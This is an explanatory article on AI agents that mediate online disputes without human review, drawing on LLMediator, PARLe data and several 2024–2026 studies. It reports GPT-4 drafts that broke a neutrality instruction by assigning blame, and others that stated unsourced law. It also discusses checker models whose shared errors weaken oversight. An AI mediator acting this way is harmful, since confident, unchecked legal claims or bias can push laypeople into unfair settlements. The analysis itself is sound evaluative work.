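# AI agents that answer disputing parties without human review

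## What it means for an AI agent to join a dispute unsupervised

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can take part in online disputes between people. When a customer and a shop argue over a refund in a chat window, for example, a model can add its own messages to the conversation. Here, "autonomous agent" means a language-model system whose messages reach the disputing parties without a person approving them first.

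*LLMediator* (Westermann, Savelka and Benyekhlef, 2023) describes a small dispute in which John sold Jane a camera online and it arrived broken. Jane wants compensation, and John blames the postal service. If they write to each other and try to agree on their own, they are negotiating. In mediation, a neutral third party helps them look for a solution but cannot impose one. The parties, not a judge, decide the outcome, as the Quebec consumer group Option consommateurs explains in *Mediation in consumer law*. In arbitration, John and Jane would hand the decision to a private third party, whose ruling would bind them. Any of these is called online dispute resolution (ODR) when it takes place on an internet platform.

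### Rewording, drafting and writing directly

A model can be involved in John and Jane's dispute to quite different degrees. LLMediator, an experimental platform that runs on OpenAI's GPT-4, has a separate feature for each level of involvement.

The mildest intervention is rewording. When a party types something angry, the platform offers a calmer version, and the party chooses whether to send it, edit it or send the original. In one test message, a tenant wrote that she had reported a water leak weeks ago, "and you did nothing", and threatened to go to court. GPT-4 kept the date of the report and a polite mention of legal action but dropped the accusation that the landlord had done nothing, which may be the most important part. Because the tenant sees the new version before the landlord does, she can put the accusation back. Westermann and colleagues considered sending the softened text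 straight to the other side but decided against it, partly because any inaccuracy could cause a misunderstanding and partly because they doubted that it was fair to put words in someone's mouth.

The model has more freedom when it drafts replies for a human mediator. The mediator presses a button, GPT-4 reads the recent messages and proposes a reply, and the mediator sends it, edits it or gives the model further instructions. Software that drafts a ruling for a human arbitrator to sign is in the same category.

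When the model writes to the parties directly, its message can be word for word the draft a mediator would have received. The only difference is that no mediator reviews it before the parties see it. Direct messaging is LLMediator's only autonomous feature. Westermann and colleagues called it the most radical use of their system, presented it as purely experimental, and wrote that considerable studies would be needed before any deployment.

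### The role decides what counts as an error

An agent that writes directly to the parties may act as a neutral, which owes both sides impartiality. It may instead represent one side, as when a shop or debt collector uses a model to argue its case in the chat. Or it may provide legal information, telling anyone who asks what the rules on refunds or deadlines are, without taking part in the bargaining.

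A draft message from the LLMediator tests shows why human review matters. The mediator had instructed GPT-4 to ask for the camera's model, value and condition. The draft included those questions, but they came after a statement to John that "part of the responsibility lies in the packaging of the item". John had just asked why he should be liable when the postal service was at fault, but the mediator had not asked GPT-4 for a view on that, and the standing prompt required it to stay neutral.

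That sentence is a mistake if a neutral writes it, even if it is true. Westermann and colleagues concede that it could look like taking a side. If an agent representing Jane writes it, it is an ordinary argument, which John should expect and can answer. If John's own agent writes it, the agent has conceded a point against the person it represents. If the sentence answers a request for legal information, it should be judged on whether it is correct, which depends on the law that governs the sale and on what the two agreed about shipping.

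A test of accuracy alone cannot show that an unsupervised agent in a dispute works, because an accurate agent can still favor one side when it serves as a neutral, or be disloyal to the party it represents.

The roles can also overlap during a conversation. In another test case, John had fallen on a road in front of Jane's apartment and wanted compensation for lost wages, while Jane maintained that she had cleared the snow. GPT-4, acting as mediator, suggested that they discuss the circumstances, including any local rules on snow removal. This suggestion is still mediation, but the obvious next question from either party is what those rules are. An agent that answers it becomes a source of legal information while both sides still see it as a neutral mediator.

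### What "live" adds

"Live" means that each message goes to the parties as soon as the model finishes it, so nobody can catch a mistake before a party reads it. The parties need not be online at the same time, and on many platforms each side replies when it suits them.

Suppose the camera cost 300 dollars, and the agent wrongly tells Jane that a buyer can never recover anything for damage in the post, so she offers to settle for 50. An hour later the operator (the company, court or platform that put the agent in the chat) notices the error and posts a correction. But John now knows that Jane was willing to take 50, and she will have trouble getting back to 300. If she has already signed a settlement, she must first get out of it, which will probably be harder than resolving the dispute about the camera.

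Parties can sign an agreement very quickly. On PARLe, a consumer platform in Quebec, a human mediator joins the consumer and the merchant in a three-way discussion. The *Aide-mémoire pour soutien au consommateur*, a guide by the Office de la protection du consommateur, shows that a party can accept the mediator's proposal on the screen. If an autonomous agent took the mediator's place, a party could accept a binding agreement minutes after reading a false statement from the agent.

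Westermann and colleagues say in mitigation that the messages would be clearly labelled as written by an AI, and that the parties remain free to disregard a mediator, who has no power to decide the dispute. This seems a fair answer to concerns about clumsy or unhelpful suggestions, but a much weaker one to concerns about false statements of law, since a layperson who could recognize such a statement as false would hardly have needed it. The researchers also accept that biased or inaccurate messages might push a negotiation towards an unfair outcome.

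### Why anyone wants this

The main argument for letting an AI agent join a dispute unsupervised is access to justice. Many people have a legal problem that is too small to take to a lawyer or a court but won't go away on its own. The Task Force on Justice, a United Nations body that Westermann and colleagues cite, estimated in 2019 that 1.5 billion people were unable to resolve their legal issues at any given time. That figure is seven years old and covers legal problems of every kind, including many that no chat between two parties would solve, but it does convey the scale of the need. Westermann and colleagues suggest that a model might reasonably write to the parties itself when the sum in dispute is too low to pay for a human mediator, or when there are too few mediators. Every dispute, however small, could then have a mediator at any hour.

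Figures from PARLe, a Quebec platform for disputes between consumers and merchants, allow a rough check of this argument. The Université de Montréal's Cyberjustice Laboratory developed the platform, which opened in November 2016, according to the laboratory's page *PARLe* (2019). Westermann and Benyekhlef both worked at the laboratory when they built LLMediator. Quebec's consumer protection agency, the Office de la protection du consommateur, runs PARLe. The consumer and merchant first negotiate alone, and either can then ask for a mediator. If mediation also fails, the agency gives the consumer a kit with the relevant articles of law and a formal demand letter to use before going to court.

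In 2023 Westermann and colleagues put PARLe's settlement rate at 70%, with 45% of cases settling in negotiation and 25% in mediation. The rate was still 70% in the year to March 2025, when the Office de la protection du consommateur counted 1,844 agreements in 2,629 files (*Rapport annuel de gestion 2024-2025*, 2025). *La facture* (2024), a Cyberjustice Laboratory note on a television programme about the platform, gives a somewhat higher average of 76%, but only 56% for car disputes. All of these rates overstate the success of online dispute resolution a little, perhaps more, because PARLe takes only disputes with merchants that have joined it, and those merchants may be more willing to settle than others.

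The mediators' share of the work looks much smaller in the newest figures. The *Étude des crédits 2026-2027* (Office de la protection du consommateur, 2026) reports that the platform handled 2,046 files between April 2025 and the end of January 2026, and that a party asked for a mediator in 246 of them. Of those, 139 settled, which is 57% of the mediated files but only about 7% of all files, compared with 25% in the earlier account. The two counts may define a case differently, so the size of the drop is uncertain. Still, most parties never ask for a mediator, and an agent that replaced the mediators would get the disputes that negotiation had already failed to settle. Some of these are hard for human mediators, who settled 62% of the retail disputes that came to them and 42% of those about vehicles.

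The Office pays nearly all of its mediators a flat CAD 225 per file. In a survey of consumers who used PARLe, the average settled dispute was worth CAD 1,005, so the fee is around 22% of that amount. For a CAD 300 camera, it would be 75%. No business would pay that much to settle a complaint, and neither would Jane, but she doesn't have to because PARLe mediation is free for consumers.

Judging by the same accounts, though, an agent would save Quebec little. The fees of all seventeen mediators on the Office's list total about CAD 48,000, while the platform's operating costs for 2025–2026 were CAD 314,166. Even if those costs include the mediators' fees, the fees are only about 15% of them. The financial case for replacing mediators is therefore weak where a public body already pays for them. It is much stronger on a marketplace or in a court system that has no mediators for small claims,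 where the parties would otherwise get no help.

Leaving out human review saves the operator the reviewer's wages, but the time it saves matters little to the parties. Disputes that settled in mediation on PARLe took 67 days on average, including the negotiation beforehand. In a process that long, the parties would barely notice if a message waited an hour for someone to read it.

### From sliders to conversation

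Software settled small claims without a human go-between before language models could hold a conversation. In February 2019, two people in England used Smartsettle ONE, a Canadian bidding tool, to end a dispute over roughly £2,000 in unpaid fees for a counselling course. The mediator Graham Ross recounts in infolaw's *Smart settlement* that neither had a lawyer. The claim had spent three months in the online court service, and a telephone mediation had failed. According to Ross, the parties settled within an hour of first using the tool. The Law Gazette attributed to Ross the claim that this was the first case of its kind in a public court in England and Wales. Ross had introduced the parties to the tool and worked with the team behind it. One case without a comparison also cannot show how often the method succeeds.

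Legal Futures' *Robot mediator settles first ever court case* describes software in which each party moves two flags along a slider that represents an amount of money. The other side can see the green flag, which marks the open offer, but not the yellow one, which is in effect a secret bid. The software analyses how both parties bid, nudges them towards each other without revealing the secret bids, and gives a better result to whoever makes the greater effort to settle. Ernest Thiessen, the tool's inventor, had already proposed such a reward with Holt in 2017, in *Resolving Insurance Claims with Smartsettle ONE™*, as a way to cut the cost of insurance claims.

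Smartsettle ONE was unsupervised in a sense, because nobody approved each nudge, but it exchanged only numbers with the parties. It could not tell the trainer that her claim was out of time or hint that the client was in the wrong, and the final figure had to lie within the range that each side had accepted. These limits made it safe but left it with a very narrow use. Nick Chan, who directs an arbitration centre in Hong Kong, argues in The Standard that the case worked because it concerned a single sum of money, whereas many disputes also involve reputation, dignity or the wish for an apology. Even the dispute over the broken camera can't quite be reduced to bidding over a sum. In one test GPT-4 suggested that John and Jane claim the damage from the postal service, an option that bidding between them would not have produced. A model can make such suggestions because it writes in plain language,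 which also allows it to tell the parties something false.

Conversational products are now on the market. Dyspute.ai, a company in New Hampshire, launched one in January 2026. The following claims are the vendor's own, from its press release, *Dyspute.ai Launches Adri V2, a 24/7 Asynchronous AI Mediation Platform*. Adri, the "AI mediator", interviews each party in a chat and adapts its questions to the dispute. It then makes the first settlement proposal itself, based on the two interviews. In every later round, the parties can vote on a proposal from Adri or make each other direct offers with the AI's help. If they agree, they finalize an AI-generated settlement agreement and pay on the platform.

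Dyspute.ai reports praise from early testers but gives no settlement or error rates. It does not say whether a person checks Adri's proposals before the parties see them. If no one does, a party could go from interview to proposal to signed agreement to payment without any human review of what Adri wrote. Dyspute.ai has also become the default mediation provider in 9to5 Docs' startup contracts, with arbitration by New Era ADR if mediation fails. Founders who sign one of these contracts with the standard clause agree to AI-led mediation before they have a dispute.

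## How an autonomous mediating agent decides when and what to write

LLMediator is an early and very simple design for an autonomous mediator. It can reword a party's message, draft a message for a mediator, or write to the parties directly. In each case, an event triggers the function, the platform sends GPT-4 some text from the chat and a short instruction, called a prompt, and GPT-4 returns a message.

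Later systems follow the same sequence, and most of their additions are meant to fix one of its steps. The dispute over Jane's broken camera shows where each step can fail.

### The trigger

Westermann and colleagues list four triggers that could make the agent write: a period of silence, a discussion that is getting heated, a fixed count of messages (every ten, for example), and a request from either party. They built only the last, because they were studying the content of the agent's messages rather than their timing. In the camera dispute, the agent writes nothing until John or Jane asks for help.

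A request is probably the safest of the four triggers, since at least one party wants the message. But some people may ask too late or not think to ask at all. The other triggers would reach them, but the agent might write at a bad moment. Jane's silence may mean that she has given up, or that she is looking for the receipt. A fixed count ignores what the messages contain. Heat is hard to measure. For its rewording function, LLMediator scans for inflammatory words, but a list of swear words would miss one of the researchers' test messages, "You are the worst friend ever, we are done!"

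An earlier system by Branting and colleagues monitored online negotiations and used silence and heated exchanges as signs that the parties needed a human facilitator. A false alarm in that system wastes a minute of the facilitator's time, but in an autonomous agent it sends both parties an unwanted message, perhaps just as they were about to agree.

In *SoCRATES* (Yun, Park and colleagues, 2026), eight language models mediated disputes between parties simulated by language models. After each party's turn, the mediator chose whether to write. The two models that wrote soonest after a drop in agreement also made the least progress towards a settlement, because they intervened often and to little effect. Early messages helped most when the parties were combative or easily angered, while later ones helped more when there were three parties or a long history to summarise. Real people may react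 differently, but one fixed interval seems unlikely to suit every dispute.

A prompt can describe the problem of when to intervene without solving it. In *CC-Mediation* (2026), a test of cross-cultural disagreements, the prompt for one mediator includes a warning that an early message misses the disagreement and a late one lets the conflict harden. However, that mediator receives the complete conversation and picks the best turn in hindsight. A live agent has to choose without knowing what the parties will write next.

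### The ten latest messages

If Jane asks for help, the platform sends GPT-4 the ten latest messages and a prompt only a few sentences long. The prompt tells GPT-4 to act as a neutral mediator, guide the two towards a settlement both can accept, and not write their messages for them. It contains no legal texts and doesn't specify which country's law applies, so anything GPT-4 writes about liability comes from its training or from what John and Jane have claimed in the chat.

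An agent that reads only the latest ten messages may miss facts that matter. In *ProMediConv*, Wei, Li and colleagues (2026) used a language model to turn 972 real mediations from published casebooks into dialogues, which average about 18 messages, half of them from the mediator. The parties usually explain what happened first and discuss solutions later. An agent writing the eighteenth message from the latest ten would not see the first seven, which contain the explanations. If John admitted in his second message that he had sent the camera in an unpadded envelope, the agent would propose a settlement without knowing that. Because the dialogues are reconstructions, their average length is only a rough guide to the length of a live chat.

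The window can also be lopsided. If the platform lets John send nine messages in a row and then ask for an intervention, GPT-4's input will include almost nothing of Jane's side.

Current models solve much of this problem because they can process the whole of a small dispute at once, while the version of GPT-4 in LLMediator could handle about 8,000 tokens, or some 6,000 words. For longer disputes, the agent can work from a summary, and the Cyberjustice Laboratory (2024) presented a function that summarises earlier messages on the platform. But a summary is also generated text and can omit an important detail, just as the reworded version of the tenant's complaint omitted her accusation against the landlord.

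### The message and its delivery

In the researchers' demonstration, one party asked for help and the agent posted a few settlement options. The drafts that GPT-4 wrote for a human mediator in the same dispute are more informative, and they are relevant here because the autonomous agent uses the same prompt and window.

When John asked why he should be liable, GPT-4, without instructions from the mediator, proposed a claim against the postal service. According to the draft, Jane could then receive compensation and "the responsibility would shift to the postal service".

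That last clause is a statement about the law with no source. Filing a claim with a carrier doesn't by itself release a seller who owes the buyer a refund. If Jane believes the sentence, she may stop asking John for money and wait for a payment the postal service has no duty to make.

Westermann and colleagues don't flag this sentence. They report that they saw no hallucinations in their experiments, which is right in the narrow sense that GPT-4 invented no statute or court case. But a confident legal conclusion that nobody has checked can mislead a party just as badly.

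The paper's own warning example is the remark that part of the responsibility lay in the packaging, which appears to side with Jane because John packed the camera. A mediator who had to approve the draft could easily have caught this remark, because she had asked only for three facts about the camera. She could have deleted it and kept the questions without knowing any law. The sentence about the postal service would have been harder to catch, because the mediator had given no instruction to compare it with, it sounds helpful to both sides, and only someone who knew the rules on damage in transit would have reason to doubt it.

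In autonomous use, the message the platform posts becomes one of the ten latest messages, so GPT-4 will read it the next time someone asks for help. The packaging draft mentions "possible solutions mentioned earlier", which suggests that GPT-4 was already building on a previous proposal. GPT-4 could build on a false statement of law in the same way.

### Watching, planning and writing as separate jobs

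Westermann and colleagues considered having a language model read every message for signs of anger, but noted that this could be expensive and slow. The mediator in *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (Hale and Gratch, 2026) uses a cheaper arrangement of two models. A small model rates the need to intervene from one to ten after each message, and a larger model writes only when the rating is above seven.

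Using a smaller model to monitor the conversation and decide when a larger model should write helps with timing, because the smaller model can detect a deadlock or a misunderstanding that contains no angry words. Someone still has to choose the threshold for intervening, and a lower one means more interruptions. Better detection also doesn't make the larger model's message more accurate or neutral.

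Other systems split the writing into steps. *Robots in the Middle* (Tan, Westermann and colleagues, 2024) treated choosing a type of intervention and composing the message as separate tasks. The simulated mediator in *ProMediate* (Liu, Sarrafzadeh and colleagues, 2025) decides first whether to intervene and then how. Wei and colleagues trained a planner that picks a strategy and a separate component that puts it into words. Their eleven strategies include finding out what happened, asking one party to take the other's perspective, and combining legal rules with moral appeals.

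An operator can limit what the agent does by editing its fixed list of strategies. For example, the operator could remove the strategy that relies on legal rules and leave the agent to ask questions and collect proposals. But even when the planner has chosen a permitted strategy, such as "ask for the facts", the agent can add an opinion while carrying it out. GPT-4 did this in the packaging draft, where the mediator's request for three facts was in effect the plan.

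### A second model as checker

When no person reviews a draft, another model can. *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (Bergen and Kraus, 2026) describes a system that prepares one party at a time for a negotiation. A critic module approves or rejects each reply before the user sees it. Its criteria mostly concern the quality of the conversation, such as asking only one question per message, and do not include legal accuracy.

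A checker given the neutrality rule could assess whether a draft assigns blame. It would have had a fair chance of stopping the packaging sentence, which openly breaks the rule. It would have been less likely to stop the postal service sentence, because a model without the relevant law can only compare the draft with its own beliefs, and models tend to share mistaken beliefs.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how often models make the same mistakes. They gave GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, all from different companies, pairs of answers and asked which was better. Each model chose correctly 91 to 93% of the time, but the models were wrong together 7.7 times as often as they would have been if their errors were independent.

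The effect on a checker can be estimated. If both models have an error rate *p*, and the correlation between their errors is *r*, the chance that the checker is wrong when the writer is wrong is

*p* + *r*(1 − *p*).

Hossain and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.56 among the three. With an error rate of 8%, the formula implies that the checker would miss about 60% of the writer's errors, compared with 8% if the two erred independently. The 60% is only an illustration, because judging pairs of answers is a different task from checking a mediator's message. Still, a checker similar to the writer would catch far fewer errors than an independent one.

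A checker built on a very different model is less likely to share the drafting model's errors. The errors of leading models had almost no correlation (0.07) with those of small, openly available ones. But the small models picked the wrong answer about a third of the time, so as checkers they would also block many drafts with no errors.

### Legal texts and fixed rules

The most direct way to address a model's tendency to invent law is to give it the relevant legal text. In retrieval-augmented generation, software searches a fixed collection of legal texts for passages that fit the question, and the model writes its answer from them. An agent given the right consumer statute would have less need to guess whether responsibility shifts to the postal service.

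A mediating agent that looks up the law before answering would still get things wrong. Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026), in *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, tested eight systems that do this on the European Union's data protection regulation and Luxembourg's civil code. The best one, which combined keyword search with GPT-5, made at least one unsupported claim in 20% of its answers about the regulation and 8% of those about the code. The worst did so in 48% of its answers about the regulation. Newer models may do better. Most of the flawed answers contained just one unsupported claim. That may be more dangerous in a dispute than an answer that is wrong throughout, because a layperson is unlikely to spot one bad claim among correct ones.

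When Das and colleagues tested the systems on questions written by legal experts, they also found high rates of unsupported claims in answers to questions built on a false assumption. John assumes that he isn't responsible for the damage because the postal service was at fault. If the law makes him responsible for damage in the post, his question is of this type, and a good answer would have to correct the assumption first. People in the middle of an argument probably ask such questions often.

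The search can fail too. *Legal RAG Bench* (2026), which uses questions on the criminal law of Victoria, Australia, reports that poor search results often lead to more invented legal claims. Even when the search finds the right text, an agent can misread it, and so show the parties a real judgment while misstating the law. *CanLegalRAGBench* (2026), a test on Canadian case law, includes an answer that presented the minority opinion in *Canada v. Vavilov* as binding.

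A stricter design takes the legal reasoning away from the model. *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (2025) outlines a system for small consumer claims, such as those under €10,000, in which the language model only reads what the parties have written and proposes a structured list of facts. Ordinary software then applies legal rules that people have written and checked. The system works only for approved jurisdictions. In the camera dispute, the model might record that the camera broke in the post and that John is a private seller, and the software would look up who bears the loss.

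Such a system can't make up a rule, but it can apply the correct rule to the wrong facts, for example if the model records John as a business. Someone also has to write the rules for every type of dispute and update them when the law changes. That seems feasible for late deliveries and unpaid invoices, but much less so for a quarrel between neighbours over snow.

Software outside the model can also limit the agent, for example by capping the number of messages per day, blocking any draft that mentions a deadline, or preventing the agent from opening the page where the parties sign. These limits hold every time, whereas a prompt only makes compliance more likely. LLMediator's prompt included an instruction to be neutral, but GPT-4 still wrote the packaging sentence. However, code can enforce only what it can recognise. It can find a date or a sum of money, but no simple rule will identify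 every sentence that favours one side.

### Logs and handover

A log helps the operator investigate when Jane complains that the agent misled her, though it doesn't stop any message from reaching the parties. The operator needs the message, the prompt, the part of the chat the model read, the legal passages it received, and the versions of the model and the rules. Without these, the operator may be unable to tell whether the model invented a rule, read an outdated statute, or repeated something John had claimed. It would also struggle to find other parties who received the same false statement.

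Handover, in which the agent stops and a person takes over, can prevent harm if it comes in time, but it is hard to decide what should trigger it. If an agent hands over cases when its confidence is low, it will keep the ones it gets wrong with high confidence. *Designing Inclusive Crypto-Asset Dispute Resolution* (2026) instead requires human oversight before any step that is irreversible or has legal consequences. Software can reliably detect when a party is about to take one of these steps, such as signing or paying.

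By then, however, the parties may have been bargaining for days on the basis of a false statement. The person who takes over would have to read the earlier messages, not just the final agreement, to notice that Jane accepted 50 dollars because she believed she was entitled to nothing. Handover also requires someone to be available, which is a problem when the agent was used because there were too few mediators.

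### LLMediator in 2026

The Cyberjustice Laboratory's main project has moved towards supporting human mediators. Its April 2026 announcement, *LLMediator Receives Major Funding to Transform Online Mediation*, described the platform as a "co-pilot" for them. It also set out plans for a tool that drafts a formal agreement from the points the parties have settled in the conversation, and for an intermediary that carries messages and proposals between parties who need not be in the chat at the same time.

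Project sheets for the summer of 2026 from the Cyberjustice Laboratory (2026) describe a planned LLMediator module that arranges both parties' accounts in a timeline and marks gaps and contradictions for mediators to see. This would help with facts that drop out of a ten-message window. The intermediary is a separate project called MediationAgent, an "autonomous shuttle mediator" that talks to one party, prepares documents and strategy, and then talks to the other. Its planned tools include web search for legal information and the ability to operate a computer. The goal for the summer was a prototype that mediates between two simulated parties, and a longer-term aim was a pilot at an ODR provider or with the bar.

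Both parties read what the agent posts in LLMediator's shared chat, so if it wrongly tells Jane that John has refused to pay anything, John can object at once. Shuttle mediation would remove this largely incidental check. If the agent writes the same thing to Jane in a private conversation, John never sees it, and Jane has no reason to doubt it.

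## What experiments show about AI mediators, and what they leave untested

Experiments can partly answer whether John and Jane can rely on messages that nobody has checked, and researchers have begun to run them. In 2024, they had a model add a single message to an invented conversation. By 2026, they had models interrupting people in live disputes, although the people were playing roles.

### Fifty invented disputes

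In 2024, Tan and colleagues, three of whom had built LLMediator, ran an early test comparing human mediators with GPT-4o, OpenAI's leading model at the time. Real mediation messages are confidential, so they invented 50 disputes about matters such as lost parcels, noise and land. Each dispute consisted of two messages from each party, after which it was the mediator's turn to write. Some of the researchers played the human mediators. None of them had experience in mediation or spoke English as a first language.

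The humans and the model first chose one to three types of intervention from a Canadian government list of 13, such as encouraging the parties to exchange information or suggesting a break. Evaluators, who had no mediation experience either, compared the choices without knowing who had made them. They rated the model's choice at least as good as the human's in 31 of 50 disputes (62%), but nine of those were ties. They preferred the model's choice in 22 disputes and the human's in 19, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

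The model did much better at writing the messages. The evaluators preferred its message in 60% of the 50 disputes and rated it at least as good as the human's in 84%. They often found the model's messages clearer, and the humans more often misunderstood the dispute or indicated who was at fault. However, GPT-4o wrote its messages from the intervention types that the humans had chosen, so these ratings measure how well it carried out a human's plan, which is only part of a mediator's job.

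In one dispute, party A wants B to delete a picture of A from social media, and B refuses and mocks A. The human mediator wrote that B must delete the picture because keeping it without A's consent "is illegal". GPT-4o suggested that B post a different picture that they both find funny. The evaluator preferred GPT-4o's message, which is understandable, since it is neutral and might get the picture removed without further conflict. But if A has a legal right to have the picture removed, A would be bargaining for something A is already entitled to. The evaluator could choose the better mediation message without finding out whether A has that right.

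### What fifty clean messages can show

Tan and colleagues also checked all 50 of GPT-4o's messages for hallucinations and harmful content and found neither. They caution that this doesn't guarantee safety on a larger scale. A sample of 50 messages is too small to rule out infrequent errors.

If each message independently has a probability *p* of containing an error, the chance of seeing no errors in 50 messages is (1 − *p*)^50, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 5.8%. So at 95% confidence, the result is compatible with any true error rate up to about 5.8%, or one message in 17.

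An agent usually sends several messages in a dispute, and the chance that at least one of *k* messages contains an error is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

If 1% of messages contained an error, 7.7% of disputes with eight messages would contain at least one. If 5.8% of messages did, 38% of those disputes would.

To show that the error rate is below 1 in 1,000 messages, an operator would need about 3,000 messages without an error, or about 4,700 if one error occurred. At eight messages per dispute, 3,000 messages would require about 375 disputes. That would take about 15 months on PARLe, the Quebec platform where parties asked for a mediator in 246 files over ten months. At an error rate of 1 in 1,000 messages, about two of those 246 files would still contain an error.

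This calculation is optimistic for two reasons. First, errors are not independent. A model that is wrong about who pays for damage in the post will probably be wrong in every dispute where the question comes up. Second, three thousand error-free messages about online purchases would be weak evidence of how the model handles disputes about unpaid rent.

Second, the calculation assumes that checkers notice every error. The LLMediator paper reports no hallucinations in its experiments, even though one draft claimed without a source that responsibility would shift to the postal service. If checkers notice only half of the errors, finding none in 50 messages is compatible with an error rate of almost 12%.

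A proper test would still be feasible. If a lawyer spent five minutes on each message, reviewing 3,000 messages would take 250 hours. That is a lot for a research group but not for a company that plans to mediate thousands of disputes.

### The jersey dispute

The next two papers use the same role-play and come from a group of researchers that started at the University of Southern California. Hale, Rakshit and colleagues (2025) designed the role-play for *KODIS* with an expert in dispute resolution, and they meant it to make people angry. A buyer has ordered a Kobe Bryant basketball jersey for a sick nephew and believes the seller sent the wrong one. The seller believes the listing was accurate and says all sales are final. Each has posted a bad review of the other.

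The two can negotiate the refund, both reviews and who should apologise. Before the chat, each player divides 100 points among these issues according to how much each one matters to them. Players earn a bonus of up to $3, depending on how many of their points the settlement secures.

The scenario provokes people. About 18% of the conversations between two humans ended with one side walking away, compared with 3.5% in a similar exercise where people negotiated a deal rather than a dispute. A player who walked away got a fixed 70 cents and gave up the chance of a larger bonus.

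In March 2026, Hale, Kim and colleagues used these conversations in *Can LLMs Mediate Synchronous Dispute Dialogues?* to test whether a model can identify when to step in. They gave GPT-4 the text of 1,782 disputes between humans, one exchange at a time, and asked it to rate the need for a mediator from one to ten. The average rating was 5.51 in disputes that ended in failure and 3.16 in those the parties settled. Ratings were also higher when the parties later reported more frustration, although GPT-4 was not given those reports.

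The model can recognise a dispute that is going badly, but it is less clear how well its rating would work as a trigger for intervention. The averages include the last exchanges, when it may be obvious that the talks are failing. Most disputes also settle without help, so even a fairly accurate rating will often flag disputes that would have settled anyway.

A rough calculation shows the size of this problem. Suppose the agent sends a message when a dispute's average rating is above the midpoint between 5.51 and 3.16, the ratings follow bell curves with the spreads the researchers report, and 18% of disputes fail. The agent would write in about three quarters of the failing disputes, but also in just under a quarter of the rest. Because far more disputes settle than fail, almost six in ten of the disputes it entered would have settled anyway. An unnecessary message does little harm if it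 only asks a question, but it could do more if it gives an opinion about who is right.

Hale and colleagues then compared the model's messages with those of novices. They paid people on Prolific, a platform for recruiting study participants, to read finished disputes and write a mediator's message where they thought one was needed. Another 106 participants each saw one dispute with a message from the model and one from a novice, without knowing who had written each. Seventy-one preferred the model's message and 35 preferred the novice's. The participants also rated the model's message as more likely to lead to a resolution, giving it 7.39 out of 10, compared with 6.33 for the novice's.

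All 106 judgments concern the same 20 disputes, so a few poor messages from novices could account for much of the gap. The researchers also used only disputes in which both the model and the novice had chosen to write, which excludes every case where the model interrupted and a person would sensibly have stayed quiet. The disputes were already over, so the researchers couldn't test whether the preferred message would have helped.

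For the second half of the paper, the researchers collected 98 new disputes, each with a human buyer, a human seller and a novice human mediator. GPT-4o then read the conversations and indicated when and why it would have intervened. Disputes were less likely to fail if the novice intervened for the same kinds of reasons as GPT-4o, such as a deadlock or a misunderstanding (*p* = .013, meaning that chance alone would produce a link at least this strong in about 1.3% of such experiments). Disputes were also less likely to fail if the novice's timing was similar to GPT-4o's, but this link was weaker (*p* = .08). The failure rate was 29% in the half of the disputes where the timing was least similar, and 11% in the other half.

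The mood of the dispute could explain the result on timing more simply than GPT-4o's skill as a mediator. In a calm dispute, both the novice and GPT-4o are likely to stay silent, which counts as perfect agreement between them. Calm disputes also tend to settle, so agreement and settlement could occur together even if the mediator didn't help. Mood explains less of the result on reasons, because the researchers excluded disputes in which the novice never wrote. But some disputes may have an obvious problem that is easy both to recognise and to solve, which could also make agreement and settlement occur together.

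No disputant in either half of the paper interacted with an AI mediator. Hale and colleagues acknowledge this and write that a definitive statement about how well a model can mediate requires testing it between two human disputants.

### The live test

Hale and Gratch came closer to such a test later in 2026. They recruited 164 people in the United States to play the seller in the jersey dispute. Each seller had an AI mediator, a novice human mediator or no mediator.

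The AI mediator used two models. GPT-5 mini monitored the conversation and rated the need to intervene, and GPT-5 wrote to the parties whenever that rating was above seven out of ten. The threshold came from an earlier trial on KODIS conversations, where it led to more interventions in disputes that failed. No person approved the messages, so the agent was fully autonomous, but its messages had no real consequences.

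Both the human and the AI mediators could see how each party had divided its 100 points. This gave them a big advantage over mediators in real disputes, who have to find out what the parties care about, even though the parties often have reasons to hide it.

GPT-4o always played the buyer, because Hale and Gratch wanted disputes that needed a mediator and many human buyers in KODIS had not shown any anger. The test therefore shows how an AI mediates between a person and another AI, not between two people.

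| Mediator | Disputes | Ended without agreement | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 55 | 26 | 47.3% |
| None | 59 | 32 | 54.2% |
| Human novice | 50 | 29 | 58.0% |

The AI mediator had the lowest failure rate, but the differences could easily be due to chance (*p* = .53). The 95% confidence interval for the difference between the AI and no mediator runs from about 25 percentage points fewer failures with the AI to 11 points more. The experiment was too small to tell whether the AI mediator helps. If the true difference is 7 points, a trial would need about 800 disputes in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

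The effect on emotions was clearer. Hale and Gratch had GPT-4.1 rate the emotions in the seller's messages just before and after each intervention. With the AI mediator, negative emotion fell from 0.24 to 0.18 on a scale from zero to one (*p* < .01). It did not change significantly with a human mediator or with no mediator. The difference between the three groups was significant (*p* = .01).

An angry person may calm down without help, so a drop in anger after an intervention is weak evidence by itself that the intervention worked. The researchers therefore had GPT-5 mini mark the points in the unmediated disputes where it would have intervened, and compared the seller's messages before and after those points. Positive emotion also rose with the AI mediator, from 0.09 to 0.14 (*p* = .01), but the differences between the groups were not significant (*p* = .11).

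The measure of negative emotion combines anger, fear and sadness. GPT-4.1's ratings correlated moderately with people's ratings for anger (.58) but hardly at all for fear (.03). Neither anger nor fear alone differed significantly between the groups (*p* = .07 for each), so the result holds only for the combined measure. A calmer seller is also not necessarily better off, since people may sound calm because they have given up on their claim.

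The third result concerns joint gains, the total points that the two sides earn. If the buyer mainly wants a refund and the seller mainly wants the bad review removed, both can do well by trading one for the other. When there was much room for such trades, disputes with an AI mediator produced more joint points than those with a human one, but the difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (*p* = .056). The effect was significant for the seller's points (*p* = .04) but not for the buyer's (*p* = .16). This analysis doesn't include the disputes without a mediator, so it can't show that having an AI mediator was better than having none.

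One reason for the joint gains may be that the AI proposed trade-offs more often, at 38% of its opportunities to write compared with 7% for the human mediators. One of its proposals was a full refund if the buyer returned the jersey and paid for the shipping. This may be a good way to end the dispute, but the points do not reflect that the buyer may not owe the return postage if the seller did send the wrong jersey.

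All of these results are harder to apply to disputes between people because the buyer was an AI. Without a mediator, 54% of the disputes failed, three times the rate between two humans in KODIS, even though players who walked away now lost their whole bonus instead of getting 70 cents. GPT-4o was evidently a difficult opponent, and a mediator that can handle it might do better or worse with an angry person.

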